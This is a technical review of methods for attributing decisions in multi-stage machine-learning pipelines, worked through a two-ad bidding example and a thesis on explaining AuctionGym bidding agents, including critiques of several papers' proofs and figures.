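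Responsibility and average credit can disagree. The auditors simulated a version of the override that could also clear a flag when every linked wallet scored below 0.50. In eight combinations of case and language model, the gate had already cancelled all the judge's flags. The clearing rule received a credit of −1/6 anyway, because in one of the six possible orders it joins after the judge but before the gate and clears the flags itself. Its responsibility was zero, since the gate acted first in the actual run. Responsibility is the better measure for explaining one decision. The average credit shows that the rule would clear the flags if somebody removed the gate.

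The audit did not test the effect of replacing the investigating agent at the start of the chain, because the auditors gathered the evidence for each case once and kept it fixed. That agent had seen the risk scores, so even when the auditors hid them from the judge, the evidence still indicated whether a licit transaction had a high or low score, partly through how many wallets the agent had looked up.

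The auditors studied only this pipeline in depth, but they found something similar in quick checks of two published ones. In OCR-APT, a graph model selects suspicious computer activity and a language model writes an attack report about it. The auditors gave the language model 26 candidates, 18 of them benign, and it reported an attack every time, so the graph model's selection decided the outcome. But the auditors used a small local language model instead of the original one, so the published system may behave differently.

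### SETA and the tracing of failures

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) looks for the stage that fails when conditions get worse. It runs the pipeline on an input and on a disturbed copy, records what every module receives and returns, and checks whether each module's output stays consistent. For example, an object detector should find no new objects in a foggy copy of a photograph, and the objects it still finds should keep their labels and roughly their positions. The method doesn't need correct answers or neutral outputs.

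The run counts as a system failure if any module breaks any of its checks. Let $FC_i$ be the share of system failures in which module $i$ broke a check. Its attribution score is then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

The main test used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and calls one of five classifiers to read details, such as the limit on a speed sign. Chowdhury and D'Souza corrupted railway photographs with simulated weather, blur and noise. Under fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed sign classifier 0.30 and the main signal classifier 0.10, while the other three classifiers never ran.

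By the formula, these scores should add up to 1 for each kind of corruption, but the reported sums range from 0.10 for impulse noise to 1.05 for brightness, so the scores aren't shares of the blame. They can still show which module failed its checks more often under a given corruption, which was the detector in every case listed.

SETA also has a deeper problem with chains, because an upstream error can count against a downstream module. Its algorithm adds to a classifier's count whenever the classifier runs on only one of the two images. If fog in one image hides a speed sign from the detector, the classifier doesn't run on that image, and its count rises along with the detector's.

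The two-ad example has the same difficulty. Suppose the disturbance lowers $x_2$ from 1 to 0.4. Ad A wins again, and the bid falls from 1.0 to 0.55. If each stage is checked for whether its output stays about the same, both stages fail and each scores 0.5. But stage two only applied its usual rule to different numbers. Giving it the original interface values would restore the bid of 1.0 and show that the change began in stage one. The framework allows disturbances to intermediate values, which could help, but the reported tests corrupt only the input images.

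In a simpler test, SETA estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers on corrupted pictures to within two percentage points. Chowdhury and D'Souza say this identified their custom network as the weakest, but by their figures VGG16 was slightly less accurate, with a true accuracy of 79.84% against 80.00%. They describe SETA's attributions as correlational, so it is better suited to finding fragile modules to examine further than to establishing which module caused a particular decision.

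### How much depends on the neutral output

One objection to stage replacement is that the analyst can change the answer by choosing a different neutral output, and in the two-ad example the effect is large.

| Neutral output for the choice of ad | Bid at (1,1) | Amount due to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Either ad, at random | 0.775 on average | 0.225 |
| No ad, so no bid | 0 | 1.00 |

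All three rows are correct, but they are answers to different questions, just as changing the baseline changes the question for raw inputs. The first is about the agent's switch away from ad A, the second is about its skill compared with picking blindly, and the third is about whether it should bid at all. Chaughule and colleagues accept that neutral outputs are part of the claim and set them before calculating any credit.

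A neutral output is easiest to choose for a component that an operator could switch off. For example, the operator could run the system with an override disabled. A model can't be switched off if the next stage always needs its output. A sensible neutral output for such a model is whatever the operator would use instead, such as the output of the previous version or a simple rule. The result then describes the effect of a change that somebody might make.

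When the aim is to explain an error, the true value can serve as the neutral output. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) does this for forecasts of loan losses, which combine models of default, the loss after a default, and early repayment. Switching a model off means replacing its estimate with what actually happened.

Suppose, ignoring early repayment, that one model predicted that 3% of loans would default and another predicted that lenders would lose half the money on those loans, but in fact 2% defaulted and lenders lost 40%. The forecast loss was 1.5% and the actual loss was 0.8%. The default model's Shapley share of the 0.7-point gap is 0.45 points, and the other model's is 0.25. This calculation works only if someone later observes the quantities that the models predicted. When a bidding agent doesn't show an ad, for example, nobody can observe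 whether the person would have clicked on it.

Some systems need almost no neutral outputs. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among three agents that propose cryptocurrency portfolios from different data. Each agent proposes a portfolio alone, each pair proposes one after a debate, and all three produce one together. Every group therefore has real returns to compare, and only the group with no members is assigned a value by convention, which is zero. The method suits agents that can each do the whole job, but the bidding agent's policy network can't set a bid until another stage supplies a value and a click rate.

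### Whether attribution must fail in long pipelines

Guo makes a much more general objection, that no attribution method works on every multi-stage pipeline. The theorem concerns systems that alternate between retrieving documents and generating text. At any stage, the language model may write a claim from memory and present the retrieved documents as its source. Let $\varepsilon$, which is below 1/2, be the highest rate at which this happens at a stage. The theorem states that for any attribution method there is a pipeline of $k$ such stages, and a set of inputs, for which

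$$\text{expected error} \geq 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

Error here means the fraction of causal links that the method gets wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.19 for two stages and 0.65 for ten.

The proof constructs a pipeline with two text generators at every stage. One uses the retrieved documents and the other uses only the model's memory, but their output distributions are identical. The pipeline uses the memory-based generator with probability $\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that the generators' internal activity is too intertwined for a method with a limited number of tests to tell them apart. Under these assumptions, an analyst can't know whether the documents caused a particular claim.

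The last step of the proof doesn't establish the stated bound. The quantity $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$ is the chance of at least one mistake in the pipeline, but the theorem is about the average fraction of links that are wrong. A method that always credits the documents would be wrong on 10% of the links in this construction, whether the pipeline had two stages or ten. The argument supports only the claim that a completely correct account becomes less likely as the pipeline gets longer.

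The construction also leaves out a test with documents that contradict the model's memory, which could show an auditor which source the model follows. The proof compares the model's answers with and without the documents, and they are the same because the documents agree with its memory. Chaughule and colleagues ran a similar test by showing the judge risk scores that conflicted with clear evidence, and the judge followed the misleading score 96% of the time.

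Guo says that the theorem is a worst-case result and that real pipelines may allow much better attribution. The theorem also concerns what happened inside a stage, where the model drew on either documents or memory. Finding out which stage decided is often easier, because an operator can record the values that pass between stages, replace them and rerun the later stages, which takes one calculation for the two ads.

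## What to do about hard choices and random draws between stages

Merging and black-box querying differ most on hard choices. In the two-ad example, black-box querying attributes the full 0.50 rise in the bid. The merged model's gradients attribute 0.02 to $x_1$ and 0.18 to $x_2$, leaving 0.30 unattributed. An analyst who wants the speed of gradients therefore has to handle the argmax. Some repairs change the function being explained, while others keep it and add a rule for dividing the jump.

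### Why gradients miss the switch

We can write the agent's choice as a list with a 1 for the winning ad and a 0 for every other ad. This list changes only at exact ties between scores, so its derivative with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere, as *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) notes.

Integrated gradients adds up slopes over stretches of the path, but a switch happens at a single point, which has no length. If the output is smooth along the path except for jumps of size $J_1, \dots, J_m$, then

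$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i + \sum_{k} J_k$$

The two-ad path has one jump, of 0.30, which comes from the term $0.3v$ in the bidding rule. Any such jump is 0.3 times the difference between the values of the two tied ads, so the gradients can miss larger changes in the bid when the values in a catalogue vary more. Chrysopoulos drew ad values from a lognormal distribution, which produces a few values far above the rest.

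### Training a model to imitate the choice

One fix is to train a regressor, a model with numerical outputs, to predict the chosen ad's value and click rate from the context. Gradients can then flow from the bid back to the context.

Chrysopoulos decided against this because every new simulation would need its own regressor, and the imitation would get worse as the simulations became more complex. He also expected the regressor to pass on values that don't belong to any ad. In the two-ad example, a smooth imitation might return $v = 1.5$ and $p = 0.33$ at the tie, leading to a bid of 0.70. The real agent bids 0.52 just before the switch and 0.82 just after. A trained policy network has only received values from the catalogue, so its response to 1.5 could be almost anything.

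Even a very accurate imitation can give a bad explanation. Suppose its bids differ from the real ones by $0.01\sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$, which is never more than 0.01. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the two inputs are equal, so the error is zero at every point. But the error's slope there is 1 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$. Integrated gradients would therefore add 1 to the attribution for $x_1$ and subtract 1 from the attribution for $x_2$, and the attributions would still pass the completeness test. Most trained regressors are smoother than this, but ordinary training fits only outputs, not slopes.

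### Passing on the maximum

Chrysopoulos also tried a repair that keeps the original allocation model. It takes the maximum of value times click rate over all the ads, which has a usable gradient, and divides it by the value of the chosen ad. An ordinary argmax looks up that value, which enters the calculation as a constant. The result is the chosen ad's click rate:

$$\frac{\max_a v_a\,\hat{p}(x,a)}{v_{a^*}} = \frac{v_{a^*}\,\hat{p}(x,a^*)}{v_{a^*}} = \hat{p}(x,a^*)$$

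Away from ties, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the winning product, $v_{a^*}\nabla\hat{p}(x,a^*)$. Dividing by the constant $v_{a^*}$ leaves $\nabla\hat{p}(x,a^*)$. A program that looks up the winning click rate by its index has the same gradient, so taking the maximum does not change the integrated gradients. On the two-ad example the credits are again 0.02 and 0.18, and the jump in $v$ is still unexplained. Chrysopoulos acknowledges that this version leaves out the choice of the value.

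The repair has the advantage of keeping the bids the same as the original agent's, apart from rounding. The gradient at the actual input correctly describes how the bid responds to the context as long as the same ad keeps winning. If all the ads in the catalogue were equally valuable, the integrated gradients would also be complete.

The attributions can still be unstable when two ads stay close together along the path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows this with the function $\max(y_2 - y_1,\; y_1 - y_2)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$. When $y_1$ is 1 and $y_2$ moves from just below 1 to just above it, the attribution to $y_1$ flips from 1 to −1, although the output is close to zero in both cases.

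The same thing can happen to a bidder. Suppose both ads are worth 1 and have click rates $0.4 + 0.1x_1$ and $0.4 + 0.1x_2$. The bid is then $0.5 + 0.05\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no jumps. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(1, 1.01)$. The Shapley value divides the credit almost equally in both cases.

### Replacing argmax with softmax

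*Softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With the score $s_a = v_a\,\hat{p}(x,a)$, the weight of ad $a$ is

$$w_a = \frac{e^{s_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{s_b/\tau}}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the best ad. At a high temperature, all the ads get similar weights, and as the temperature approaches zero, the best ad gets all the weight. The stand-in passes on the weighted averages of the values and click rates, so stage two bids on a blend of ads.

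The temperature strongly affects both the bids and the explanation in the two-ad example, where the real bids are 0.50 and 1.00.

| Temperature | Bid at (0,0) | Bid at (1,1) | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.54 |

At a temperature of 1, the two ads have nearly equal weights at both inputs because their scores differ by at most 0.3. The attributions are complete, but they account for a 0.19 rise in a bid that the agent never makes. Comparing the stand-in's bids with the real ones would reveal this problem, which a completeness test on the stand-in alone would miss.

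Lower temperatures reproduce the real bids, but they confine the switch to a short stretch of the path. At a temperature of 0.001, nearly all of the switch happens within a fiftieth of the path. With 50 evenly spaced steps, integrated gradients would estimate the jump at 0.75 if a step fell exactly on the tie, and at 0.04 if the tie fell midway between two steps. The convergence delta would show the error, and using more steps would fix it.

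### The credits as the smoothing vanishes

The credits in the last row of the table follow from the slope of the boundary between the two ads. Let $L$ be ad B's lead, which is its expected worth minus ad A's:

$$L = (0.2 + 0.6x_2) - (0.4 + 0.1x_1) = -0.2 - 0.1x_1 + 0.6x_2$$

The softmax weight of ad B depends only on $L/\tau$. At a very low temperature, the weight changes only close to the tie, where $L = 0$, and the bid rises by 0.30 as the weight goes from 0 to 1. The slopes of the weight in the two inputs are in the same proportion as the slopes of $L$, which are −0.1 and 0.6. Both inputs increase at the same rate along the path, so $L$ rises by 0.5 per unit of path, with −0.1 of that from $x_1$ and 0.6 from $x_2$. The jump divides in the same proportion:

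$$x_1: \; 0.30 \times \frac{-0.1}{0.5} = -0.06 \qquad\qquad x_2: \; 0.30 \times \frac{0.6}{0.5} = 0.36$$

Adding the 0.02 and 0.18 from the smooth parts of the path gives −0.04 for $x_1$ and 0.54 for $x_2$, and these sum to 0.50. In general, a jump of size $J$ contributes the following to input $i$, with the slopes taken at the tie:

$$J \cdot \frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial L/\partial x_i}{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\partial L/\partial x_j}$$

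The credit for $x_1$ is negative because a higher $x_1$ helps ad A, which delays the switch to the more valuable ad. The Shapley value gave $x_1$ a positive credit of 0.025. It uses only the four combinations of baseline and actual values, and $x_1$ never affects which ad wins in those. Both explanations are complete, but $x_1$ lowers the bid in the first and raises it in the second.

The formula becomes unstable when the path runs nearly parallel to the boundary, because the denominator is then small. At the input $(5, 1.2)$, ad B wins by only 0.02 and the bid is 0.56 above the baseline bid. The jump adds −0.68 to the credit for $x_1$ and 0.98 to the credit for $x_2$, for totals of −0.45 and 1.01. The Shapley values are 0.125 and 0.435. The smoothed credits are correct for the path, but a person affected by the decision would struggle to understand how one input's contribution could be almost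 twice the total change in the bid.

### Argmax forward, softmax backward

The *straight-through* trick uses the real choice to compute the bid and the softmax slope only to compute gradients. In code, the list passed forward is the argmax list plus the softmax list, minus a copy of the softmax list that the software treats as a constant. The two softmax lists cancel in the output, but only the one that isn't treated as a constant has a gradient.

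*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) traces the method to a 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues and calls it biased because it replaces the missing slope of the choice with an approximation. The usual temperature is 1. Chrysopoulos used the method for his softmax version of the bidding agent, and it worked less well than passing on the maximum.

On the two-ad example, the straight-through model always gives the correct bids of 0.50 and 1.00. But at a temperature of 1, integrated gradients gives 0.01 to $x_1$ and 0.23 to $x_2$, so the credits still fall 0.26 short of the rise in the bid. At a temperature of 0.1 the credits are −0.03 and 0.50, and at 0.01 they match the ordinary softmax's credits to two decimals.

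That agreement depends on the simple bidding rule. The straight-through gradient uses stage two's slope at the real interface values, where $v$ is either 1 or 2. Suppose stage two were flat around both values and rose only between them, as might happen in a network with saturated units. The measured slope in $v$ would then be zero, so the jump in $v$ would get no credit at any temperature. An ordinary softmax with a low temperature and enough steps would recover the whole jump, because it passes through the values in between.

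The evidence for straight-through gradients comes mainly from training. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses them to fit models of random reactions and argues that training needs only a useful direction for adjusting the parameters. An explanation also needs the right amounts, and a gradient that gives a useful direction can still leave half of the bid's rise unexplained.

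Even in training, straight-through gradients can produce poor results. *AAC* (Le and Ngo, 2026) used them to select landmarks that speed up route searches. On directed graphs, the trained selection scored lower on average than a simple rule that spreads the landmarks far apart, even though the paper proved that the softened problem has the same best solution as the original.

### Crediting the jump itself

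*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) keeps the original function and assigns credit for its jumps directly. The method covers any function of the form $f(x) = g(x, D(x))$, where $g$ is smooth enough to have gradients and $D$ is constant except where an input crosses a threshold. A neural network stacked on a tree ensemble has this form, because a decision tree's output changes only at thresholds.

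The calculation first finds the points where the straight path from the baseline to the input crosses a threshold. It then splits the function along the path into $f = f_C + f_D$, where $f_C$ is continuous and $f_D$ contains all the jumps and is constant between crossings. Ordinary integrated gradients explains $f_C$, and a separate rule divides each jump in $f_D$.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes the simplest case, in which the path crosses a threshold in one input and that input receives the entire jump. Suppose the two-ad agent showed ad B whenever $x_2$ exceeded 0.4, instead of comparing expected worth. The path would cross the threshold at the same point as before, and the bid would again jump by 0.30. The entire jump would go to $x_2$, for totals of 0.02 and 0.48.

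If the path crosses thresholds in several inputs at the same point, the method calculates Shapley values from the outputs in the surrounding regions. This could be slow with many inputs, but Merrill and colleagues report that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one threshold.

They claim that theirs is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms. The list begins with the familiar requirements that the credits add up and that an input the function ignores gets nothing. To these they add four axioms:

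- Swapping the roles of two inputs swaps their credits, provided the function is continuous between the two points.
- Only the function's behaviour near the path matters.
- An input with the same value at both ends gets no credit.
- Reversing the path reverses the sign of every credit.

The proof relies on the uniqueness of integrated gradients for smooth functions. Later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim, and these weaken this proof too.

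The proof covers only boundaries perpendicular to the input axes, which is a more serious limitation for the bidding agent. An argmax over learned scores has a boundary wherever two scores are equal. In the two-ad example, this boundary is the sloping line $x_2 = 1/3 + x_1/6$, and in a real agent it would usually depend on every input that affects either score. Merrill and colleagues suggest assigning the credit at right angles to such a boundary, which gives −0.06 and 0.36 here, but they say their proof doesn't extend to this case. They also warn that different ways of smoothing a jump can give different credits.

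For example, a decision tree that imitates the argmax can only approximate the sloping line with a staircase of thresholds. If the path crosses the staircase once, $x_2$ gets 0.30 and $x_1$ gets nothing. If the path crosses into ad B's region, returns to ad A's when $x_1$ passes its own threshold, and then crosses into ad B's again, $x_2$ gets 0.60 and $x_1$ gets −0.30. Which of these happens depends on where the steps fall, however small they are. With equal steps, the attributions averaged over all possible step positions are −0.06 for $x_1$ and 0.36 for $x_2$, the same as the smoothed result.

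The smoothed credits are therefore a reasonable convention, though no uniqueness proof supports them. An analyst can calculate them without softmax. The analyst runs stage one at points along the path to find where the winning ad changes, then repeatedly halves the interval around each change to locate the tie. The jump is the difference between the bids on either side, and the gradient of the lead at the tie determines how to divide it. This takes a few dozen extra runs per switch and leaves the deployed function unchanged. It can miss a brief switch if the points are too far apart, but the attributions would then usually fail the completeness test.

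### Random draws

A pipeline with random draws can produce different outputs for the same input, so the analyst has to decide whether to explain the average output, one particular draw, or the distribution. The bidding agent has two sources of randomness, the noise in its choice of ad and the draw of the shading factor.

**The average output.** Averaging the bid over the noise in the choice of ad also smooths out the jump. Suppose the noise in ad B's lead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and stage two receives the unperturbed click rate, as in AuctionGym. Near a tie, a small change in the context then changes each ad's probability of winning instead of suddenly switching the winner. Applied to the average bid, integrated gradients attributes −0.04 to $x_1$ and 0.53 to $x_2$, which add up to the full rise in the average bid. The smoothing comes from the system's own noise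 rather than an arbitrary temperature, so the analyst is explaining the agent's actual behavior.

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* argues that computing the exact gradient of an average requires a separate pass for every option, which is feasible only for very small problems. AuctionGym's default catalogue has 12 ads, so running a pass for each seems manageable for a single decision. But an average can describe an outcome that never occurs. At the tie in the two-ad example, the average bid is 0.67, while the agent bids either 0.52 or 0.82.

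**One particular draw.** To explain a past bid, the analyst can fix the random numbers at the values the agent used, if somebody recorded them. The pipeline then becomes a deterministic function, although it still contains the hard choice. The analyst can also treat the noise as an input with a baseline of zero and attribute part of the bid to it. If noise led the agent to choose ad A at $(1,1)$, the bid would be 0.55 instead of 1.0, so the noise would account for −0.45. An explanation of the average bid would not include this effect.

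The shading factor is easier to handle because the draw equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard random number, and this formula is differentiable. Chrysopoulos found that the standard deviation was always about 0.01, almost all of it a fixed amount that the code adds to the network's output. He therefore tried explaining the bid at the mean shading factor to remove noise, but explaining the sampled bid worked better in his tests.

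Even a small spread matters to a black-box analyst. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in the shading factor, bids for an ad worth 2 have a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two separate queries has a standard deviation of about 0.028, which is larger than the Shapley value of $x_1$. Using the same random number in both queries removes most of this noise.

**The distribution.** The analyst can instead explain the mean and standard deviation separately, or a probability such as the chance of bidding more than 0.8. This is useful when the analyst is concerned about risk. A context feature could make very high bids more likely without changing the average bid, and only an explanation of the distribution would show this.

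### An optimizer as a stage

An optimizer that plans a route or schedule from a model's predictions also makes a hard choice, from far more options than a catalogue of ads contains. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues describe this choice geometrically, as a division of the space of predictions into regions, each with its own best decision.

Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *CF-OPT*, use gradients with such pipelines by asking a different question. Instead of dividing credit among the inputs, they look for a *counterfactual*, a small change to the inputs that would lead to a different decision. The predictor turns inputs $x$ into costs $\varphi(x)$, and the optimizer picks the cheapest feasible decision. If the original decision is $y_0$ and the alternative is $y_{\text{alt}}$, the cost gap is

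$$h(x) = \varphi(x)^\top (y_{\text{alt}} - y_0)$$

The alternative is at least as good as the original when this gap is zero or negative. The gap changes smoothly with the predicted costs, so it has a useful slope even though the chosen decision has zero slope in the inputs almost everywhere. Gradients therefore have to pass only through the predictor, and the optimizer needs no stand-in.

The search has to keep the change small while closing the gap. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues relax the requirement on the gap into a penalty and minimise

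$$\ell(x_0, x) + \lambda h(x) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\, h(x)^2$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance from the original input $x_0$. (The equation sets the target gap to exactly zero for simplicity.) The search moves $x$ downhill on this total while raising $\lambda$ for as long as the gap stays positive, so the penalty grows until the alternative is good enough.

In the two-ad example, ad B's lead corresponds to the cost gap. At $(1,1)$ the lead is 0.3, and the nearest point where ad A does equally well is about $(1.08, 0.51)$. The gradient of the lead points directly away from that point, so the search only has to move in the opposite direction. The gradient of the choice itself is zero, so it gives the search no direction.

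The method can also search for inputs at which the alternative is the best decision, or at which the original is worse than the best by a chosen percentage. Both searches run the optimizer at every step. When Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues tested route planning on grids of different sizes, the number of steps needed to make an alternative the best decision grew quickly with grid size, while the other two searches scaled well.

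Their main test used maps from the game Warcraft. A neural network estimates the cost of crossing each area from a 96-by-96-pixel image, and an optimizer finds the lowest-cost path between opposite corners. Directly changing the pixels produced a different path, but the new map looked almost identical to the old one. Such a change exploits a weakness in the network and gives a person no usable reason for the route.

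To get realistic maps, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each map into 64 numbers and reconstructs it. They then searched over those numbers, penalizing combinations unlike those of real maps. They also trained the autoencoder to preserve the predicted costs, because an ordinary one could change the best path just by reconstructing the map. With these additions, the search produced visible changes to the terrain.

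The search guarantees only a local solution, so a smaller change might exist. It also requires a differentiable predictor and continuous inputs, which rules out tree ensembles and categorical inputs such as an applicant's type of employment. An advertiser can learn from a counterfactual what would have led the agent to show ad A, but not how much of the bid of 1.0 came from $x_2$, because a counterfactual doesn't divide the output among the inputs.

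## A merged bidding agent and what the experiment found

Chrysopoulos tested the max and softmax repairs on trained bidding agents by comparing the explanations with the behaviour of the original, unmerged agents. His main result was that the softmax version accounted for more of the change in the bid than the max version did, but ranked the inputs less accurately. This is a problem for anyone who judges the quality of an explanation by its completeness.

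### The simulator and its agents

Each AuctionGym auction starts with a randomly drawn context vector $x$. Once the winning bidder has shown its ad, the simulator decides at random whether a click follows. The true click rate of ad $a$ is

$$p(x,a) = \sigma(\phi_a \cdot x + \beta_a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The simulator draws the weights $\phi_a$ at the start and never reveals them to the bidders. But the researcher knows them and can check whether an explanation of the click-rate model picks out the right inputs, which would be impossible with records from real auctions.

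AuctionGym offers three ways of learning to bid from past auctions. One fits a model $\hat{u}(x,a,b)$ of the profit from each possible bid, and it goes wrong if the model is wrong. Another reweights past profits according to how likely the new policy is to make the same bids, which gives noisy results if the new policy differs greatly from the old one. The *doubly robust* estimator, which Chrysopoulos used, combines the two. It scores a policy $\pi$, as Chen (2023), in *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, sets out, by

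$$\hat{U}(\pi) = \sum_{(x,a,b,u)} \left( \int \hat{u}(x,a,b')\,\pi(b'|a,x)\,db' + \big(u - \hat{u}(x,a,b)\big)\frac{\pi(b|a,x)}{\pi_0(b|a,x)} \right)$$

(This is a different Chen from the one who introduced G-DeepSHAP.) The first term is the profit that the model predicts for the new policy's bids. The second term corrects that prediction using the model's error on the recorded profit $u$. Here $\pi_0$ is the policy that made the recorded bid.

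Chrysopoulos trained three agents at a time in first-price auctions, with two agents in each auction. Training took 50 rounds of 10,000 auctions, and the agents updated their policies after each round. The context vectors had 5, 10, 20, 40 or 50 numbers, a fifth of which he hid from the agents because real advertisers also bid with incomplete information. After training, he generated new auctions with the same settings and explained the agents' bids.

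### What the merged agent leaves out

Chrysopoulos checked two simplifications at each context size: leaving out the noise in the choice of ad, and ignoring the spread of the shading factor.

| Context size | Noise changed the chosen ad | Average spread of shading factor | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.0102 | 0.0107 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| 20 | 2.9% | 0.0100 | 0.0112 |
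| 40 | 3.5% | 0.0101 | 0.0119 |
| 50 | 3.8% | 0.0101 | 0.0134 |

The disagreement over ads occurs in only 3 or 4% of cases, but it could produce a large share of the total error in the bids because a different ad can have a very different value.

Chrysopoulos concludes that the policy network contributes at most a tenth as much to the spread as the fixed 0.01 that the code adds. This is true of the averages, but the largest spread, 0.0134, includes 0.0034 from the network.

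### How the thesis scores an explanation

Chrysopoulos wanted to know which inputs matter to an agent in general, so he combined the explanations of many bids. He rescaled the attributions so that every bid counted equally, took their absolute values, and averaged them. Without the absolute values, positive and negative attributions would mostly cancel, because the inputs are as likely to be above their mean as below it. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the bid.

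He compared this ranking with one from the original pipeline, including its noise. To get the second ranking, he altered one input at a time and recorded the average absolute change in the bid. He used separate sets of auctions for the two rankings, because reusing the same auctions inflated the scores of small samples.

His main score, *total ordering*, is the share of positions at which both rankings have the same input. He preferred it to cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and was 0.959 for two lists that agreed at only a fifth of the positions. But total ordering is so strict that if the only difference between two rankings is that the last input in one is first in the other, no position matches and the score is zero.

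The score also falls as inputs are added, even for a random ranking, which scores $1/n$ on average with $n$ inputs. That is 0.25 for the four visible inputs of the smallest context and 0.025 for the 40 of the largest. Chrysopoulos therefore also used *top-k recall*, the share of the $k$ most important inputs in the pipeline's ranking that also appear in the explanation's top $k$.

### Three gradient methods compared

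Chrysopoulos used the max version of the merged agent to compare DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT-style attributions over several baselines. The table gives the time ordinary processors took to explain all three agents' bids. He marks several of the longer times as approximate because they varied between runs.

| Method | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
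|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 8.4 s | 8.5 s | 9.1 s | 10.6 s |
| Integrated gradients | 59 s | 5 min | 15 min | 65 min |
| DeepSHAP, 10 baselines | 10.5 s | 16 s | 40 s | 7.2 min |
| DeepSHAP, 100 baselines | 7.1 min | 61 min | 390 min | no result |

DeepLIFT also matched the original pipeline's ranking best on average at every sample size. Chrysopoulos used only DeepLIFT in his later experiments, where it explained 50,000 cases in under a minute.

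Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass for each step along the path, however many inputs there are. This fits his own timings, in which the running time of all three methods hardly changed with the number of inputs. He is therefore wrong to say that integrated gradients is slow because it needs several passes for each input dimension.

The table probably also overstates how long integrated gradients takes on large samples. Explaining ten times as many cases should take about ten times as long, but it took about 66 times as long.

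DeepSHAP took 40 seconds to make 50,000 comparisons, about seven minutes to make 100,000, and an hour to make 200,000. The time for 100,000 was about the same whether it compared 10,000 cases with 10 baselines or 1,000 cases with 100 baselines. Each doubling of the work multiplied the time by about ten, probably because the program ran short of memory. Processing the cases in smaller batches might have made both slower methods usable, although DeepLIFT would still have been faster.

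### More inputs and a different baseline

DeepLIFT's total ordering score fell as the context grew, whatever the sample size. This is hard to interpret because a random ranking's score falls too. Chrysopoulos also points out that inputs with nearly equal effects can swap places by chance, especially when there are many inputs.

The random shading factor adds to this problem. Taking absolute values prevents the random differences between bids from cancelling, so for an ad worth 2, an input with no effect would appear to change the bid by about 0.023.

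Top-k recall was better, and it was very high for the few most important inputs. The high recall at small $k$ is more convincing evidence because that is where a random ranking does worst. An advertiser could reasonably use these explanations to find the few inputs that most affect an agent's bids, but not to compare inputs in the middle of the ranking.

Chrysopoulos tested two baselines: the true mean of the context, which he knew from the simulator's settings, and the mean of the sampled data. The choice of baseline significantly affected the scores. Larger samples didn't improve the average score much, but with the true mean as the baseline, they consistently improved the worst scores. He thinks larger samples are less sensitive to differences between agents, some of which win often and learn well while others rarely win.

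The effect of the baseline is surprising because the two means should be almost the same. With 1,000 cases, the sample mean of an input typically differs from the true mean by about 3% of that input's standard deviation. If two ads are nearly tied at the baseline, a shift this small could change which one wins and so alter every explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, since each context size had only three agents.

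He also tested explanations of the click-rate model alone against the simulator's true weights. The pattern was the same, with much less variation between agents and sample sizes. If an agent has learned the wrong weights, a faithful explanation will match those weights and so score worse on this test.

### A larger ad catalogue

When Chrysopoulos increased each agent's catalogue from the default 12 ads to 30, with a context of 40 numbers, training became unstable. He raised the number of auctions per round from 10,000 to 50,000, but two of the three agents still failed to settle on a stable policy.

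DeepLIFT's explanations were clearly more faithful for the one agent that trained successfully. A badly trained agent can still have a faithful explanation, so poor bidding alone doesn't explain the difference. Chrysopoulos suggests that the unstable agents' choices of ad were still very noisy, and the merged version leaves that noise out. Measuring how often the noise changed the agents' choices would test this, but he reports the disagreement rates only by context size.

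A catalogue of 30 ads is still small for a large advertiser, so the experiment provides little evidence that the approach works on catalogues of realistic size. The first obstacle, however, was training the agents rather than explaining them.

### Why the softmax version did worse

The attributions missed the change in the bid by up to about 0.1 with the max version and by about 0.01 with the softmax version. The improvement may be less than tenfold, because the first figure is a maximum and the second seems to be a typical value. However, the softmax version's ranking agreed less well with the original pipeline's. Chrysopoulos describes this loss of quality as systematic and offers several possible reasons.

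**The forward and backward passes don't match.** Chrysopoulos's softmax version uses the straight-through trick, so it computes the bid from the real choice and the gradients from softmax. The two-ad example shows how this can credit the wrong input. For the small move from $(0,0)$ to $(0.3, 0.3)$, the max version's integrated gradients correctly give the whole rise of 0.015 to $x_1$. His softmax formula has no temperature setting, so its temperature is effectively 1, and straight-through gradients then give 0.012 to $x_1$ and 0.017 to $x_2$, although $x_2$ affects only the losing ad.

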